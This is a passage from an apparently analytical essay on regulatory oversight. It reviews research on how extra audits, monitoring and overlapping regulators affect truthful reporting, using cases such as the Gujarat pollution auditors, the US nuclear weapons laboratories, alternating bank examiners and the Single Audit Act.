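Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, found that Italian banks filed more reports after an inspection, especially when the authorities followed it with some kind of action. The increase was not limited to low-quality reports. This is compatible with Takáts's theory, in which stricter enforcement improves reporting up to a point. In the example, the bank starts to report everything only when the fine passes about $357,000, and Italian banks may have been below their equivalent of that level.

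### Checking the auditors in Gujarat

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides stronger evidence that an extra layer of checks can make reports more truthful. Since 1996, the state has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. The auditors visit three times a year, measure the plant's pollution and report to the regulator. But the plant chooses and pays them, so a lenient auditor gets more work. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (some $480) for an audit, usually less than it would cost to take all the measurements, so some auditors presumably did not take them all.

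In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) sent independent engineers to repeat the auditors' measurements. For airborne particles, the auditors had reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the legal limit, but the engineers found only 19% in that range. The engineers found 59% of plants above the limit, compared with 7% in the auditors' reports. The auditors had evidently chosen readings that would satisfy the regulator without attracting attention.

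The researchers then worked with the regulator to test a different system. They took 473 plants and randomly chose about half, for which

- the researchers assigned an auditor at random;
- a central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements;
- engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings;
- auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers' earned more in the second year.

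Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut such false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution at the plants under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

Average pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations, almost entirely because the dirtiest plants polluted less. Accurate reports put these plants at the most risk, since the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, mostly for extreme violations. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed.

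The extra checks in Gujarat were harder to adapt to than the Chilean ones. The engineers measured pollution directly, so auditors couldn't satisfy them with paperwork alone. Auditors also couldn't predict which readings the engineers would repeat, unlike the Chilean fish vendors who learned when to expect an agent. In addition, auditors no longer lost business by reporting high pollution.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depended on each other, because auditors facing only repeat measurements would still have gained from a reputation for leniency, and auditors given only higher pay could have kept the extra money and carried on as before. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when auditors began to earn more for accuracy, which suggests that this payment had its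 own effect.

The experiment made auditors more truthful, but this doesn't show that plants became more candid. Plants were not asked to volunteer anything, and they still knew when the auditors were coming, so they could have run more cleanly on those days. The experiment also lasted only two years. Duflo and colleagues warn that the effect could weaken over a longer period if the engineers began to collude with the auditors they were checking.

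## How distrust leads overseers to add more checks

The researchers in Gujarat tested their extra checks and showed that they worked. Overseers more often add checks because something has gone wrong, and they rarely find out whether the additions helped. An accident or a scandal makes a regulator trust a firm less, so it examines more of the firm's work. It then finds more faults, partly because it has looked at more, and takes them as proof that it was right to be suspicious.

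Suppose one in 50 maintenance records at a plant contains an error. An inspector who reads 500 records finds about 10 errors. After an accident, a larger team reads 2,000 records and finds about 40. The plant is as careful as before, but a regulator that counts errors will conclude that the plant has become four times worse. Comparing error rates, which are about 2% in both inspections, avoids this mistake as long as both teams look for the same kinds of error.

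Checks are also easier to add than to remove. Suppose a yearly inspection costs $200,000 and lowers the risk of a $10 million accident by one percentage point. It prevents an average of $100,000 of damage a year, half of what it costs. Keeping it is over-verification, which means checking so much that the information from another check no longer justifies its cost. But the official who decides whether to keep the inspection doesn't pay for it herself, and she may lose her job if she cancels it and the accident happens.

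She may also believe the public wants toughness, though there isn't much evidence that toughness increases trust in a regulator. Grimmelikhuijsen, Aleksovska and colleagues (2024), in *Does enforcement style influence citizen trust in regulatory agencies?*, ran a survey experiment with 5,765 people in six countries. Information about enforcement had no overall effect on trust in the regulator, although strict and punitive styles raised it slightly, but not consistently across countries. The experiment concerned how regulators treat offenders, so it is weak evidence of how the public would react if a regulator dropped an inspection and an accident followed.

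### What supervisors conclude from watching

In 1958 the psychologist Lloyd Strickland tested whether watching someone can create distrust by itself. Participants supervised two fictitious subordinates and monitored one, chosen at random, more closely than the other. The subordinates did similar work with similar results, but the supervisors placed more trust in the one they had watched less, according to Schweitzer, Ho and Zhang (2018), in *How Monitoring Influences Trust*. When the supervisors could choose whom to watch more closely on a second task, they picked the same person, according to Pfeffer, in *Learning Corner With Jeffrey Pfeffer*.

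The supervisors had no evidence that the subordinate they had watched more closely was less honest. They probably credited his good work to their supervision, but credited the other subordinate's good work to the man himself. Pfeffer calls this the paradox of surveillance, because a worker whose boss is always watching never has a chance to show that he can be trusted. A regulator could make the same mistake by attributing a firm's clean record to the regulator's own inspections.

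Schweitzer and his colleagues found that people can also make the opposite mistake. They had 80 pairs of participants play a game for at least 10 rounds. In each round the first player had five points and could pass some of them to the second. The experimenters quadrupled whatever he passed, and the second player decided how much to send back. The first player saw his partner's decision in some rounds, but didn't learn the rest until the experiment was over.

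In about half of the pairs, the second player knew in advance which rounds the first player would see. These second players cooperated in 88% of the watched rounds but only 35% of the unwatched ones. The first players still passed points in 83% of unwatched rounds, compared with 94% of watched ones, a difference that could be due to chance. They made no clear profit on the points they passed unwatched. The more good behaviour they had seen, the more points they risked when they couldn't see. A regulator that makes only announced visits could likewise come to trust a firm that behaves well only during those visits.

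In the other pairs, the second player never knew whether her partner would see what she did, and the result was closer to Strickland's. When the first player saw 80% of rounds instead of 40%, second players cooperated in 83% of rounds, up from 71%. But first players passed points in only 80% of rounds, down from 94%. They trusted their partners less even though their partners cooperated more and they saw more of what their partners did. Only 37 pairs played this version, so the result needs repeating.

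Decision Science News describes an earlier experiment with 210 participants, which suggests that people make some allowance for announced checks. Participants who saw their partner behave well trusted him less if he had known they would be watching. Together, the experiments suggest that overseers discount good behaviour by people who know they are being watched, but not reliably by the right amount.

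### How much a passed check should count

The right amount follows from Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a belief when new evidence comes in. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a probability t that a firm is trustworthy. A trustworthy firm passes a given check with probability a, and an untrustworthy one passes with probability b. After a pass, the regulator's trust should be

(t × a) / (t × a + (1 − t) × b)

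If the regulator watches a firm so closely that it complies whether or not it is trustworthy, both types of firm pass 100% of the time. Trust that starts at 50% then stays at 50%, however many checks the firm passes. Suppose instead that the regulator makes unannounced spot checks, which trustworthy firms pass 95% of the time and others 50%. One pass raises trust from 50% to about 66%, and a second to about 78%.

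An announced visit falls between these cases. If trustworthy firms pass 99% of the time and other firms pass 95% of the time because they prepare for the visit, one pass raises trust only from 50% to 51%. A firm would have to pass 16 announced visits to earn as much trust as it would by passing one unannounced check.

A failed check changes an overseer's trust much more than a passed one. Under the spot check, a trustworthy firm fails 5% of the time and an untrustworthy one 50%, so a single failure cuts trust from 50% to 9%. After two passes, a failure would cut it from 78% to 27%. It takes four passes to make up for one failure. Similarly, in two later versions of Schweitzer and colleagues' game, one instance of bad behaviour lowered participants' willingness to trust about four times as much as one instance of good behaviour raised it. An overseer who loses trust quickly and regains it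 slowly may therefore be reasoning correctly.

The calculation favours replacing some announced visits with a smaller number of unannounced ones. But in the laboratory, people reacted worst to control they hadn't expected, so a regulator should tell firms that it makes unannounced checks, but not when. The calculation also works only if inspectors can see the fault. When they can't, as with Boeing's disconnected warning light, both kinds of firm pass every check, so passing should not raise trust that a firm would report the fault.

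A firm's disclosures can give a regulator evidence of its honesty that inspections can't. Suppose trustworthy firms report 60% of the faults that inspectors would miss, and other firms report 5%. If a regulator is 50% confident that a firm is trustworthy, a single such report should raise that to 92%, far more than a passed spot check does. A regulator that examines everything may find most faults before the firm can report them, and so lose one of its best ways of telling which firms are honest. If it responds to a report with more inspections, it also gives the firm a reason not to report again.

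In theory, repeated inspection can restore trust. Achim and Knoepfle (2025), in *The Tension between Trust and Oversight in Long-term Relationships*, model an overseer who repeatedly decides whether to fund an agent, such as a donor giving aid to a government. She can pay for an inspection, which always reveals the truth. When her trust is high, the agent slacks off and her trust slowly declines until she starts inspecting at random. When her trust is low, the relationship can either recover or collapse. The agent makes an effort only if he expects an inspection that will restore his funding, and the overseer pays for an inspection only if she expects to find an improvement, so each may wait indefinitely for the other to act.

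In the model, voluntary disclosure can end this stalemate by giving the overseer a reason to inspect. It doesn't help when trust is high, because the agent then gains by hiding his lack of effort. Making inspections easier can do harm, since the overseer may then inspect so often that the relationship is no longer worth the agent's effort. However, the overseer in the model can also stop the funding and end the relationship, which a government can't easily do with the laboratories that maintain its nuclear weapons.

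### Countries that regulate more and trust less

Distrust and regulation may also sustain each other across a whole society. Aghion, Algan and colleagues (2010), in *Regulation and Distrust*, compared countries and found that those with more regulation had much less trust. The pattern held for trust in other people, corporations and political institutions, and for several kinds of regulation, including rules on products, employment and court procedures.

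"Regulation and Distrust" (Aghion, Algan, Cahuc and Shleifer, 2010) presents a model in which distrust leads the public to demand regulation, and regulation then discourages trust from forming. Similar countries can therefore settle into different stable states, one with high trust and light regulation, the other with low trust and heavy regulation. The model also implies that where trust is low, citizens ask the state to regulate more, despite being aware that its officials are corrupt.

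A comparison of countries can't show that regulation destroys trust, because something else, such as a history of fraud, could cause both regulation and distrust. It also measures how citizens feel about each other and about institutions, not an inspector's opinion of a factory. The study makes the loop more plausible but doesn't show that it operates between regulators and firms.

In *The Audit Society*, Power, an accounting professor, describes how medical, environmental, teaching and many other audits have joined the traditional audit of accounts in Britain and North America since the early 1980s. He attributes this growth to political demands for accountability and thinks it suggests "the pathologicality of excessive checking" (quoted in Times Higher Education's *In checking, we trust*). He also thinks audits impose their own values on the work they cover, much as auditors in Chile unintentionally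 pushed officials towards contracts with a shorter paper trail.

Power's argument became very popular, but the evidence for it is weaker than its reputation suggests. Maltby criticises the 1994 paper in which Power first set it out in *There is no such thing as audit society*, but acknowledges the argument's extraordinary success among academics and journalists. In *The audit society - second thoughts*, Power (2000) accepts that many of his claims need more empirical support and that researchers still had to show that auditing had grown outside Britain too.

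### The American nuclear weapons laboratories

The best-documented case of accumulating checks is at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the three American nuclear weapons laboratories, which contractors run for the government. Their main overseer is the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-independent agency within the Department of Energy (DOE). The department's own inspectors and its inspector general also check the laboratories, as do state and local regulators, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

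The National Research Council's *Managing for High-Quality Science and Engineering at the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2013) reviews studies of the laboratories from 1995 to 2010 and lists excessive outside reviews among four problems that those studies repeatedly identified. The Galvin Task Force, which reported to the Secretary of Energy in 1995, counted about 30,000 requirements in the department's orders to certain major laboratories and at least 12 layers of management between the assistant secretary for defence programmes and a bench scientist. The department had even required the laboratories to attach a copy of its terms and conditions to the file for each of thousands of small purchases.

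In 2003 another commission counted the reviews of a single Livermore directorate, the one responsible for nuclear weapons.

| Type of review | Number |
|---|---|
| NNSA headquarters reviews of programmes | 38 |
| Outside safety inspections, audits and assessments | 35 |
| Outside peer reviews of programmes | 17 |
| University of California panels and councils | 17 |
| Joint reviews of contract performance | 4 |
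| University of California peer reviews of science | 5 |

Not all of the 116 reviews were audits in the usual sense. The University of California, which ran the laboratory at the time, conducted 22 of them itself, and others were peer reviews, which are a normal part of science. The 73 headquarters reviews and safety checks are a better measure of the burden of outside oversight, although it is unclear from the count how many of them overlapped.

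The department described trust as vital to success in its strategic plan, but the Galvin Task Force called its constant directing and ordering "a countervention of the value of trust". The task force also reported that audits had lowered morale and led more staff to leave. Later panels blamed low morale on other causes. A 1999 commission cited job cuts and doubts about the country's commitment to the work, and a panel that reported on the 2000 fiscal year cited widely publicised security breaches and the recriminations that followed.

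Those breaches show how an incident can add to oversight even when reformers want to simplify it. Congress created the NNSA in response, citing "poor organization and failure of accountability", and intended it to have considerable independence. But the department kept its own rules and inspectors, so the laboratories answered to two sets of officials. In 2005, an expert group concluded that excessive regulation from outside the NNSA was raising costs at Pantex, a weapons plant in Texas. The department responded with an intensive review of the NNSA's procedures.

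No single official could have removed all the checks. In 2009 a congressional commission pointed out that neither the Secretary of Energy nor the head of the NNSA controlled the audits by the inspector general, the safety board and the GAO. The safety board could only make recommendations, but a 2005 task force said these had the "implicit status of requirements". In 2009 the contractors proposed that, when failures occurred, the department hold contractors accountable for their performance instead of issuing new requirements. The National Research Council could not tell what effect that proposal had.

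A 2014 panel led by Norman Augustine, a former head of Lockheed Martin, and Richard Mies, a retired admiral, also concluded that excessive and uncoordinated inspections, audits and data requests added little value and "may detract from the desired safety or security outcome", as Physics Today's *Relationships between NNSA and weapons labs are works in progress* (2017) reports. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) promised to appoint an official to coordinate audits and prevent duplication, but a March 2017 review found that the laboratory directors had not yet noticed any decline. The review also found that the inspector general and the Government Accountability Office were still inflexible about deadlines and about using information that others had already collected.

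By 2018 relations between the contractors and the NNSA's local managers had improved at the three sites that reviewers had visited the previous year. The National Academies' *Report 2 on Tracking and Assessing Governance and Management Reform* (2018) praised a new peer review system that the NNSA had tried out at Livermore and in Nevada. Participants looked for problems in how a site checked its own work and how well its overseers used the results, but they didn't grade the site. This should make it safer for staff to speak openly, though nobody measured whether they did. The reviewers still heard complaints about inefficiency, and they could not judge most of the NNSA's reforms because the agency had set no baselines or measures of success.

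The panels agree unusually closely, but they relied partly on testimony from people at the laboratories, who have an interest in fewer audits. The counts show that the checks accumulated and that many people found them wasteful, but none of them measures candour, so the claim that the laboratories told their overseers less as a result is an inference.

### The failures behind the checks

The overseers had good reasons to be suspicious. Besides the security breaches, there had been serious safety lapses, which shut down the plutonium facility at Los Alamos and led to the previous contractor losing its contract eight years early, according to Defense Daily's *GAO Finds That Los Alamos Safety Culture ‘Needs Improvement,’ According To NNSA*. The NNSA thought the new contractor, which took over in 2018, had made the laboratory somewhat safer but still had work to do.

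Spending has been a problem for even longer. The GAO has kept the department's oversight of its contractors on its list of high-risk areas since 1990 (GAO, 2026). GAO's *Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2026) found that cost overruns on the NNSA's major construction projects had grown from $2.1 billion in its 2023 assessment to $4.8 billion by June 2025, and combined delays from 9 years to 30.

Outside auditors can also find what officials closer to the work miss. GAO's *Additional Steps Needed to Improve Cost Estimates for Fixed Price Subcontracts* found that the contractors had generally underestimated the cost of fixed-price building work completed in the 2023 fiscal year. The NNSA, which works with the contractors every day, had done little to check how they made their estimates. Without an outside audit, the problem might have gone unnoticed for longer. Familiarity may be part of the reason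 officials miss such problems, since the study of commercial banks and their audit partners found that auditors missed more infractions once trust was high.

However, these failures don't show that more checks would have helped. Many of them happened when the laboratories were already among the most heavily reviewed organisations in the country. Supporters of oversight can say that things would have been worse without it, and critics can say that managers were too busy with reviews to notice the real problems. There is no similar laboratory with fewer checks whose record could settle the argument.

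Overseers occasionally relax their scrutiny. The GAO took the NNSA's projects costing less than $750 million off its high-risk list, and the NNSA told Congress in 2016 that it was delivering its projects 5% under budget overall. The GAO apparently came to trust the NNSA somewhat more because of good results on smaller projects, though later overruns on major projects suggest that it was right not to extend that trust to all of them.

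### The 2025 order to cut reviews

In March 2025 the Secretary of Energy ordered changes to the rules for construction projects, partly to reduce administrative burdens on the laboratories. The changes would let less senior officials approve projects costing up to $300 million and require fewer independent reviews of projects costing between $300 million and $1 billion. GAO's *Department of Energy* (2026), published in July, examined what had happened since. The department and the NNSA were managing 80 projects, worth up to $65.5 billion, at contractor-run sites, and the changes could affect 66 of them.

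Officials said in March 2026 that the formal revision of the rules was on hold, but parts of the department had gone ahead. Its Office of Science had let laboratory directors, who work for the contractors, approve key stages of 20 projects at nine laboratories. The NNSA was still writing guidance on which independent reviews to drop. Officials expected the changes to save time and money, but the GAO warned that dropping reviews could make cost estimates less reliable and delay the discovery of problems. It cited a 2026 peer review that had helped the NNSA plan for rising costs on a project in New Mexico.

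The changes are too recent to have shown any effect. They also cover only construction, so the laboratories' safety and security audits continue as before. The changes could offer a rare chance to learn what happens when an overseer removes checks, but the department and the NNSA had not set specific goals or measures for them as a whole. They planned to rely on existing evaluations of individual contractors, which can't show whether the policy is working. Both agreed to the GAO's recommendation that they set such goals. Until they do, people who want the old reviews restored will be able to cite a large overrun on any of the 66 projects, whether or not the reviews would have prevented it.

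## What changes when several bodies audit the same firm

The weapons laboratories answered to several overseers, none of whom could cancel another's reviews. An ordinary firm can be in the same position if a national agency, a city and an insurer all inspect its boiler every year. Staff spend three days escorting inspectors instead of one. They may also face conflicting demands, for example if the agency wants them to test the safety valve under pressure and the insurer forbids it. Each inspector may look less carefully because two others are coming. A manager who tells the insurer about a crack has to consider that the agency and the city may hear of it too.

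Careless inspectors are less likely to catch a firm that stays silent, and a report shared between regulators increases the penalties a firm can expect for confessing. Both directly affect Kaplow and Shavell's comparison of penalties. Wasted time and contradictory rules affect disclosure less directly, by leaving engineers with less time to look for faults and perhaps less goodwill towards whoever asks about them.

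### When three audits find less than one

Suppose a careful audit finds a particular fault half the time. If three bodies each carry out a careful audit, and one auditor's success tells us nothing about another's, all three miss the fault only 12.5% of the time. Together they find it 87.5% of the time. But suppose each auditor relaxes because the others are looking, and finds the fault only 20% of the time. The chance that at least one of them finds it is then

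1 − 0.8³ = 48.8%

The fault is slightly more likely to remain after three visits to the firm than after one careful audit.

Auditors have to relax a lot before several of them detect less than one careful auditor would. If the careful auditor finds a fault 50% of the time, three auditors do worse only if each one's success rate falls below about 20.6%. At 30% each, at least one of the three still finds the fault 65.7% of the time, so overlapping audits waste effort long before they reduce detection.

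The assumption that auditors succeed or fail independently is more doubtful. Suppose 40% of faults leave no trace in a firm's records, and all three auditors read only the records. Each can still find half of all faults by catching five-sixths of those that do leave a trace. But together they find just under 60% of all faults, rather than the 87.5% expected if they were independent, because they all miss the faults that leave no trace. A fourth auditor who reads the same records would find almost nothing new.

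The same arithmetic applies to disclosure. The firm in the earlier penalty example reports a fault if the chance of detection is above 20%. If one audit would find a subtle fault 8% of the time, the firm stays silent. Three equally careful and independent audits raise the chance to 22%, and the firm reports. If each auditor is less careful and would find the fault only 4% of the time, the combined chance is 11.5%, and the firm stays silent.

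The best-known version of this argument is about guards at nuclear facilities. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged Congress to add guards, but the political scientist Scott Sagan (2004) warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that this could make the facilities less secure. Any new guard might be working for the terrorists, guards might leave the work to one another, and the extra protection might make people overconfident and lead them to take more risks. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, built a computer simulation of the argument, which can test whether it is coherent but not whether real guards behave this way. In the simulation, infiltration alone could make extra guards counterproductive. Shirking wasted effort and made infiltration more damaging, while overconfidence didn't cause a backfire by itself.

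The effect of shirking depends on how much each added guard reduces everyone's effectiveness. In Sagan's example, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that the result changes if each addition instead reduces effectiveness by 15% of its current level, or by 5%. The table shows the combined effectiveness under each assumption if guards succeed or fail independently.

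| Number of guards | Each addition subtracts 15 points | Each addition cuts effectiveness by 15% | Each addition cuts effectiveness by 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Only Sagan's assumption produces a collapse, and Bunn notes that no public data showed which assumption was right. He also thinks extra guards could make each other more effective, because people tend to run away when they feel hopelessly outnumbered. In Gujarat, having engineers repeat auditors' measurements may similarly have made the auditors more effective, although the auditors were also paid more for accuracy.

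The value of a second auditor also depends on what the first one wants. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, models a legislature or other political principal that decides how many agencies to assign to a task. Extra agencies can help the legislature when the agencies' aims differ from its own. They help less if even one agency roughly shares the legislature's aims, and several agencies may then achieve less than one, because each leaves the effort to the others. The legislature may not need a second agency if it can take the job away from the first.

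### Whether auditors relax when others are looking

American banks provide a partial test, because their supervisors and outside auditors check some of the same things, such as whether a bank has set aside enough money for bad loans. Ghosh, Jarva and Ryan (2017), in *Do Bank Regulation and Supervision Displace Bank Auditing?*, compared audits of banks with audits of similar firms that have no such supervisors. Auditors charged the banks less and finished sooner, which suggests they did less work. The difference was larger when supervision was more intense, measured for example by the regulators' budgets.

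The auditors may have been right to do less, since banks disclosed fewer weaknesses in their internal controls than the other firms did and corrected their published accounts less often. But an auditor who looks less closely also finds fewer weaknesses, so these counts, like counts of self-reports, could be low even if the banks had just as many problems.

There is better evidence of a gap in the checking of banks' reported profits. Banks were more likely than similar firms to report profits slightly above the previous year's, and had longer runs of rising profits. Both patterns can mean that managers are adjusting the figures. Small adjustments hardly affect a bank's ability to pay its debts, so supervisors have little reason to look for them, but investors care about them. The auditors seem to have cut back on work that the supervisors were not doing in their place. Ghosh and his colleagues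 accept that something other than supervision could explain the difference between banks and similar firms. They measured the auditors' effort and the quality of the accounts, but not what banks volunteered to auditors or supervisors.

### The cost of answering to several agencies

The broadest evidence on cost comes from Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova (2022), in *Regulatory Fragmentation*, who used the Federal Register, the US government's daily record of rules, proposals and notices. They sorted its text into 100 topics and calculated how widely agencies shared each one. A topic's score is 1 minus the sum of the squares of the agencies' shares of the text. If one agency writes 5% of the words on a topic and another writes 95%, the score is

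1 − (0.05² + 0.95²) = 0.095

If they write half each, the score is 0.5. Each listed company's score is the average for the topics in its annual report, weighted by each topic's share of the report.

When a company's score rose by one standard deviation, its overheads the following year rose by about $1 for every $100 of assets. Its productivity and profitability fell slightly, by 3% to 5% of a standard deviation. The comparison allowed for the amount of regulation, so these effects seem to come from the number of agencies involved as well as the number of rules. The published version (Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova, 2025) adds that small firms became more likely to leave their industry.

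Kalmenovitz and colleagues also tried to separate duplication from inconsistency. Two agencies duplicate each other if they ask for the same pollution figures on different forms, and are inconsistent if one wants metric units and the other imperial. Agencies that write a document together are unlikely to contradict each other, so the researchers looked at companies whose main topics the agencies mostly wrote about jointly. The effect on overheads was about a fifth smaller for these companies, and the researchers conclude that inconsistency costs more than duplication. The support for this is weak, because about four-fifths of the effect remained. Some of that remainder may still come from inconsistency, since these companies also dealt with some rules that agencies had written separately.

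This study examines cost and performance, and it measures fragmentation by how many agencies write about a company's business, not how many inspect it. Its closest measure to disclosure is lobbying spending, which fell as fragmentation rose. The researchers think this is because companies were less sure which agency to lobby. Lobbyists pass on information, so agencies may have learned less. But companies also lobby for favours, so a drop in spending doesn't necessarily mean that agencies were worse informed.

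Agencies may have little incentive to reduce the overlap. Kalmenovitz and colleagues found that federal employees were more likely to be promoted when their agency was more active, particularly when it moved into topics outside its main expertise.

European Union regional development spending has a similar problem with more layers. National authorities check the projects, separate national auditors check the authorities, and the European Commission and the European Court of Auditors can check both. Mendez and Bachtler (2011), in *Administrative reform and unintended consequences*, call the growth of these checks an "audit explosion" and argue that it had unintended side effects. Their study concerns how officials administer the funds and doesn't measure candour.

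Factories that supply several international brands can also face an audit from each customer, sometimes against different codes of conduct. Kuruvilla (2021), in *Private Regulation of Labor Standards in Global Supply Chains*, analysed about 40,000 factory audits and reports that nearly half relied on unreliable or falsified records. Falsified records are more direct evidence about candour than overhead costs are. However, the figure doesn't compare factories with many auditors to factories with one, and a factory that could lose a big order over its overtime records has a reason to falsify them even for a single customer.

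### Bank examiners who take turns

State and federal examiners used to visit many American banks in the same year. The Riegle Act of 1994 reduced this burden by having them alternate, with one examination every 12 or 18 months. The federal examiner comes from the Federal Reserve or from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits. Because the law fixes the rotation, a bank can't choose the easier examiner when it is in trouble. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, could therefore compare how the two kinds of examiner treated the same bank. Their main sample covered state-chartered banks with assets below $10 billion between 1996 and 2010, according to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*

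State and federal bank examiners apply the same rules and give each bank a rating for its overall condition. Federal examiners lowered the rating almost twice as often as state examiners, who partly undid this by raising ratings more often. The gap was widest in ratings of management quality, which leave the most room for judgement.

Banks also reported more bad loans under federal examiners. Because the rotation was fixed, their loans should have been about equally sound under both, so banks probably reported a smaller share of their bad loans under state examiners. This is the closest that research on overlapping audits comes to measuring how much firms admit. But banks are required to report these figures, and the researchers think the increase reflects examiners ordering banks to correct their books. Some of the changes in banks' accounts began before the federal examiners arrived. If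 the increase in bad loans was among them, banks were admitting more because they expected a tougher examiner, but the early changes could equally have been increases in capital.

Other research supports the idea that banks admit more to strict examiners. *Financial statements and reality*, an analysis of revisions to banks' quarterly reports, found that banks with new difficulties often significantly understated them, intentionally or not, and that examinations helped to uncover them. Costello, Granja and Weber (2019), in *Do Strict Regulators Increase the Transparency of Banks?*, found that strict regulators were more likely to make banks correct these reports. According to Chicago Booth's *Would Stricter Regulators Prevent the Next Financial Crisis?*, strict regulators focused on errors that made banks look better capitalised than they were. These studies measured the accuracy of required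 reports, so they too provide little evidence about what banks volunteer.

Alternating between federal and state examiners could in theory encourage banks to volunteer more, because a bank that fears the tougher federal examiner might confide in the state examiner. Agarwal and colleagues thought this unlikely. The supervision experts they consulted knew of no extra information that banks disclosed because of the difference between examiners. Alternation could also reduce disclosure to federal examiners, since a bank with a doubtful loan may prefer to raise it with the state and hope the matter is closed before federal examiners return.

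State examiners seem to have been lenient mainly because they were concerned about the local economy. They were more lenient where unemployment was high, and the gap between state and federal examiners widened when local conditions were bad, which is when banks most need close supervision. State agencies also had less money and fewer skilled staff. The concern for the local economy fits the part of Ting's model in which a second agency helps because the first has different aims. A federal examiner is useful to Congress if state examiners are reluctant to harm local lending.

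A bank gets less of the stricter examiner's attention when two examiners take turns than when both come every time. Supervision became significantly more lenient when alternating examinations replaced simultaneous ones. States whose examiners were more lenient than their federal counterparts also had more bank failures. Some of the apparent duplication had therefore been useful, because the second examiner was stricter. The wording about harm is slightly more cautious in the published version, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014), which says that inconsistency "may" make regulation less effective.

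### Where a disclosure can travel

Having more overseers can make a firm less willing to report its own violations, even if none of them visits more often. Suppose the firm in the earlier example has a 30% chance of being caught, so staying silent costs it $300,000 on average, while reporting costs $200,000. Now add a 5% chance that the body receiving the report passes it to someone who can cost the firm another $1,000,000, such as a prosecutor or a customer's lawyer. Reporting now costs $250,000 on average, which is still less than staying silent. If three bodies receive the report and each independently has a 5% chance of passing it on, there is about a 14% chance that at least one will. This raises the average cost of reporting to about $343,000, so the firm stays silent.

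A promise of leniency from one body doesn't solve this problem unless the others honour it, and under their 2026 policy American prosecutors generally won't do so in environmental cases. Agencies that share findings to spare firms a second inspection can make the problem worse, because they may also pass on a firm's disclosures to bodies it didn't choose to tell.

In *Patient safety regulation in the NHS*, Oikonomou, Carthey and colleagues (2019) counted more than 126 organisations with some regulatory influence over NHS providers in England, in addition to 211 local groups that bought care on patients' behalf. Many of the organisations set standards or collected data, and their functions overlapped. The study didn't count inspections or measure how candid providers were, and some of these organisations may rarely contact a given hospital.

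In July 2025 a government-commissioned review by Penny Dash recommended closing or merging several of the bodies. It proposed moving the Health Services Safety Investigations Body, which investigates accidents without assigning blame, into the Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals and can prosecute them. Hospitals would then deal with one fewer body, but a nurse might be less willing to tell an investigator about a mistake if the investigator works for the same organisation as the inspectors, even if the law keeps their files apart. Having fewer overseers is likely to make staff more candid only if the merger doesn't also bring investigators closer to those who can punish.

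### Replacing several audits with one

The United States has the longest-running attempt to replace overlapping audits with a single one. Before the Single Audit Act of 1984, a city or charity with grants from several federal agencies could need a separate audit for each grant. The Act let it have one yearly audit covering all its federal money. The recipient hires a private auditor to check its accounts and its compliance with grant conditions, and the report goes to a central clearinghouse.

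The system is cheap. According to official estimates, it costs about $71 million a year for some 45,000 audits, or roughly $1,600 each, to monitor more than $1.3 trillion of spending. The estimates also imply that an audit takes the recipient's staff and others only about 21 hours on average, so the cost may be low partly because the checks are light.

Small recipients of federal money don't need an audit. For financial years starting after 26 December 2014, the government raised the threshold from $500,000 of federal spending a year to $750,000, which exempted about a tenth of the organisations that had needed one. In *Contagious Deregulation*, Hajda, Kalmenovitz and Xu (2024) studied what happened to organisations that still needed an audit. They compared auditors who had at least one client below the new threshold, and so stood to lose business, with similar auditors who had none.

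Auditors who stood to lose clients became much less critical of the ones they kept. Before the change, about 7% of audits in the sample ended in a negative opinion. At the affected auditors, that rate fell by about 3 percentage points relative to the others, a drop of just over 40%. With stricter adjustments for the type of organisation or its state, the drop was 26% to 28%. Adverse opinions, which auditors give for the most serious failings, fell by about 84%.

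Hajda and colleagues think negative opinions became less common because auditors were competing for a smaller pool of clients. An organisation that received a negative opinion was about 11% more likely to change auditors, even if it continued to receive large grants. Better behaviour among the remaining clients probably doesn't explain the drop, which was about as large among organisations that had been above $750,000 both before and after the change. In earlier years, organisations just above that level had also received negative opinions about as often as those just below it.

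Auditors in Gujarat faced the same temptation, which is more dangerous when there is only one audit because no second auditor will notice if the first is too lenient. The researchers estimate that negative opinions would rise from about 8% to 19% if auditors no longer bore the continuing costs of giving them, as might happen if government employees did the work. This figure comes from a model, so it is less certain than the drop after the reform.

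The reform exempted small organisations and didn't replace several audits with one, so the study can't show whether the 1984 change was a good idea. The study also measured auditors' opinions, not what organisations told their auditors. An organisation has some reason to be guarded with its auditor, because an agency can respond to a bad report by withholding payments or starting proceedings to bar the organisation from future grants.

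The EU has tried to reduce the overlap without leaving everything to one auditor. Its rules for regional funds between 2021 and 2027 require the Commission to use national auditors' work where it is reliable, and generally limit a project to one audit in each accounting year. This saves projects time, but if a national audit finds a fault half the time and the Commission accepts the result without checking, the two together still find it only half the time. The Commission could keep national auditors careful by repeating a small random share of their work, as the engineers did in Gujarat.

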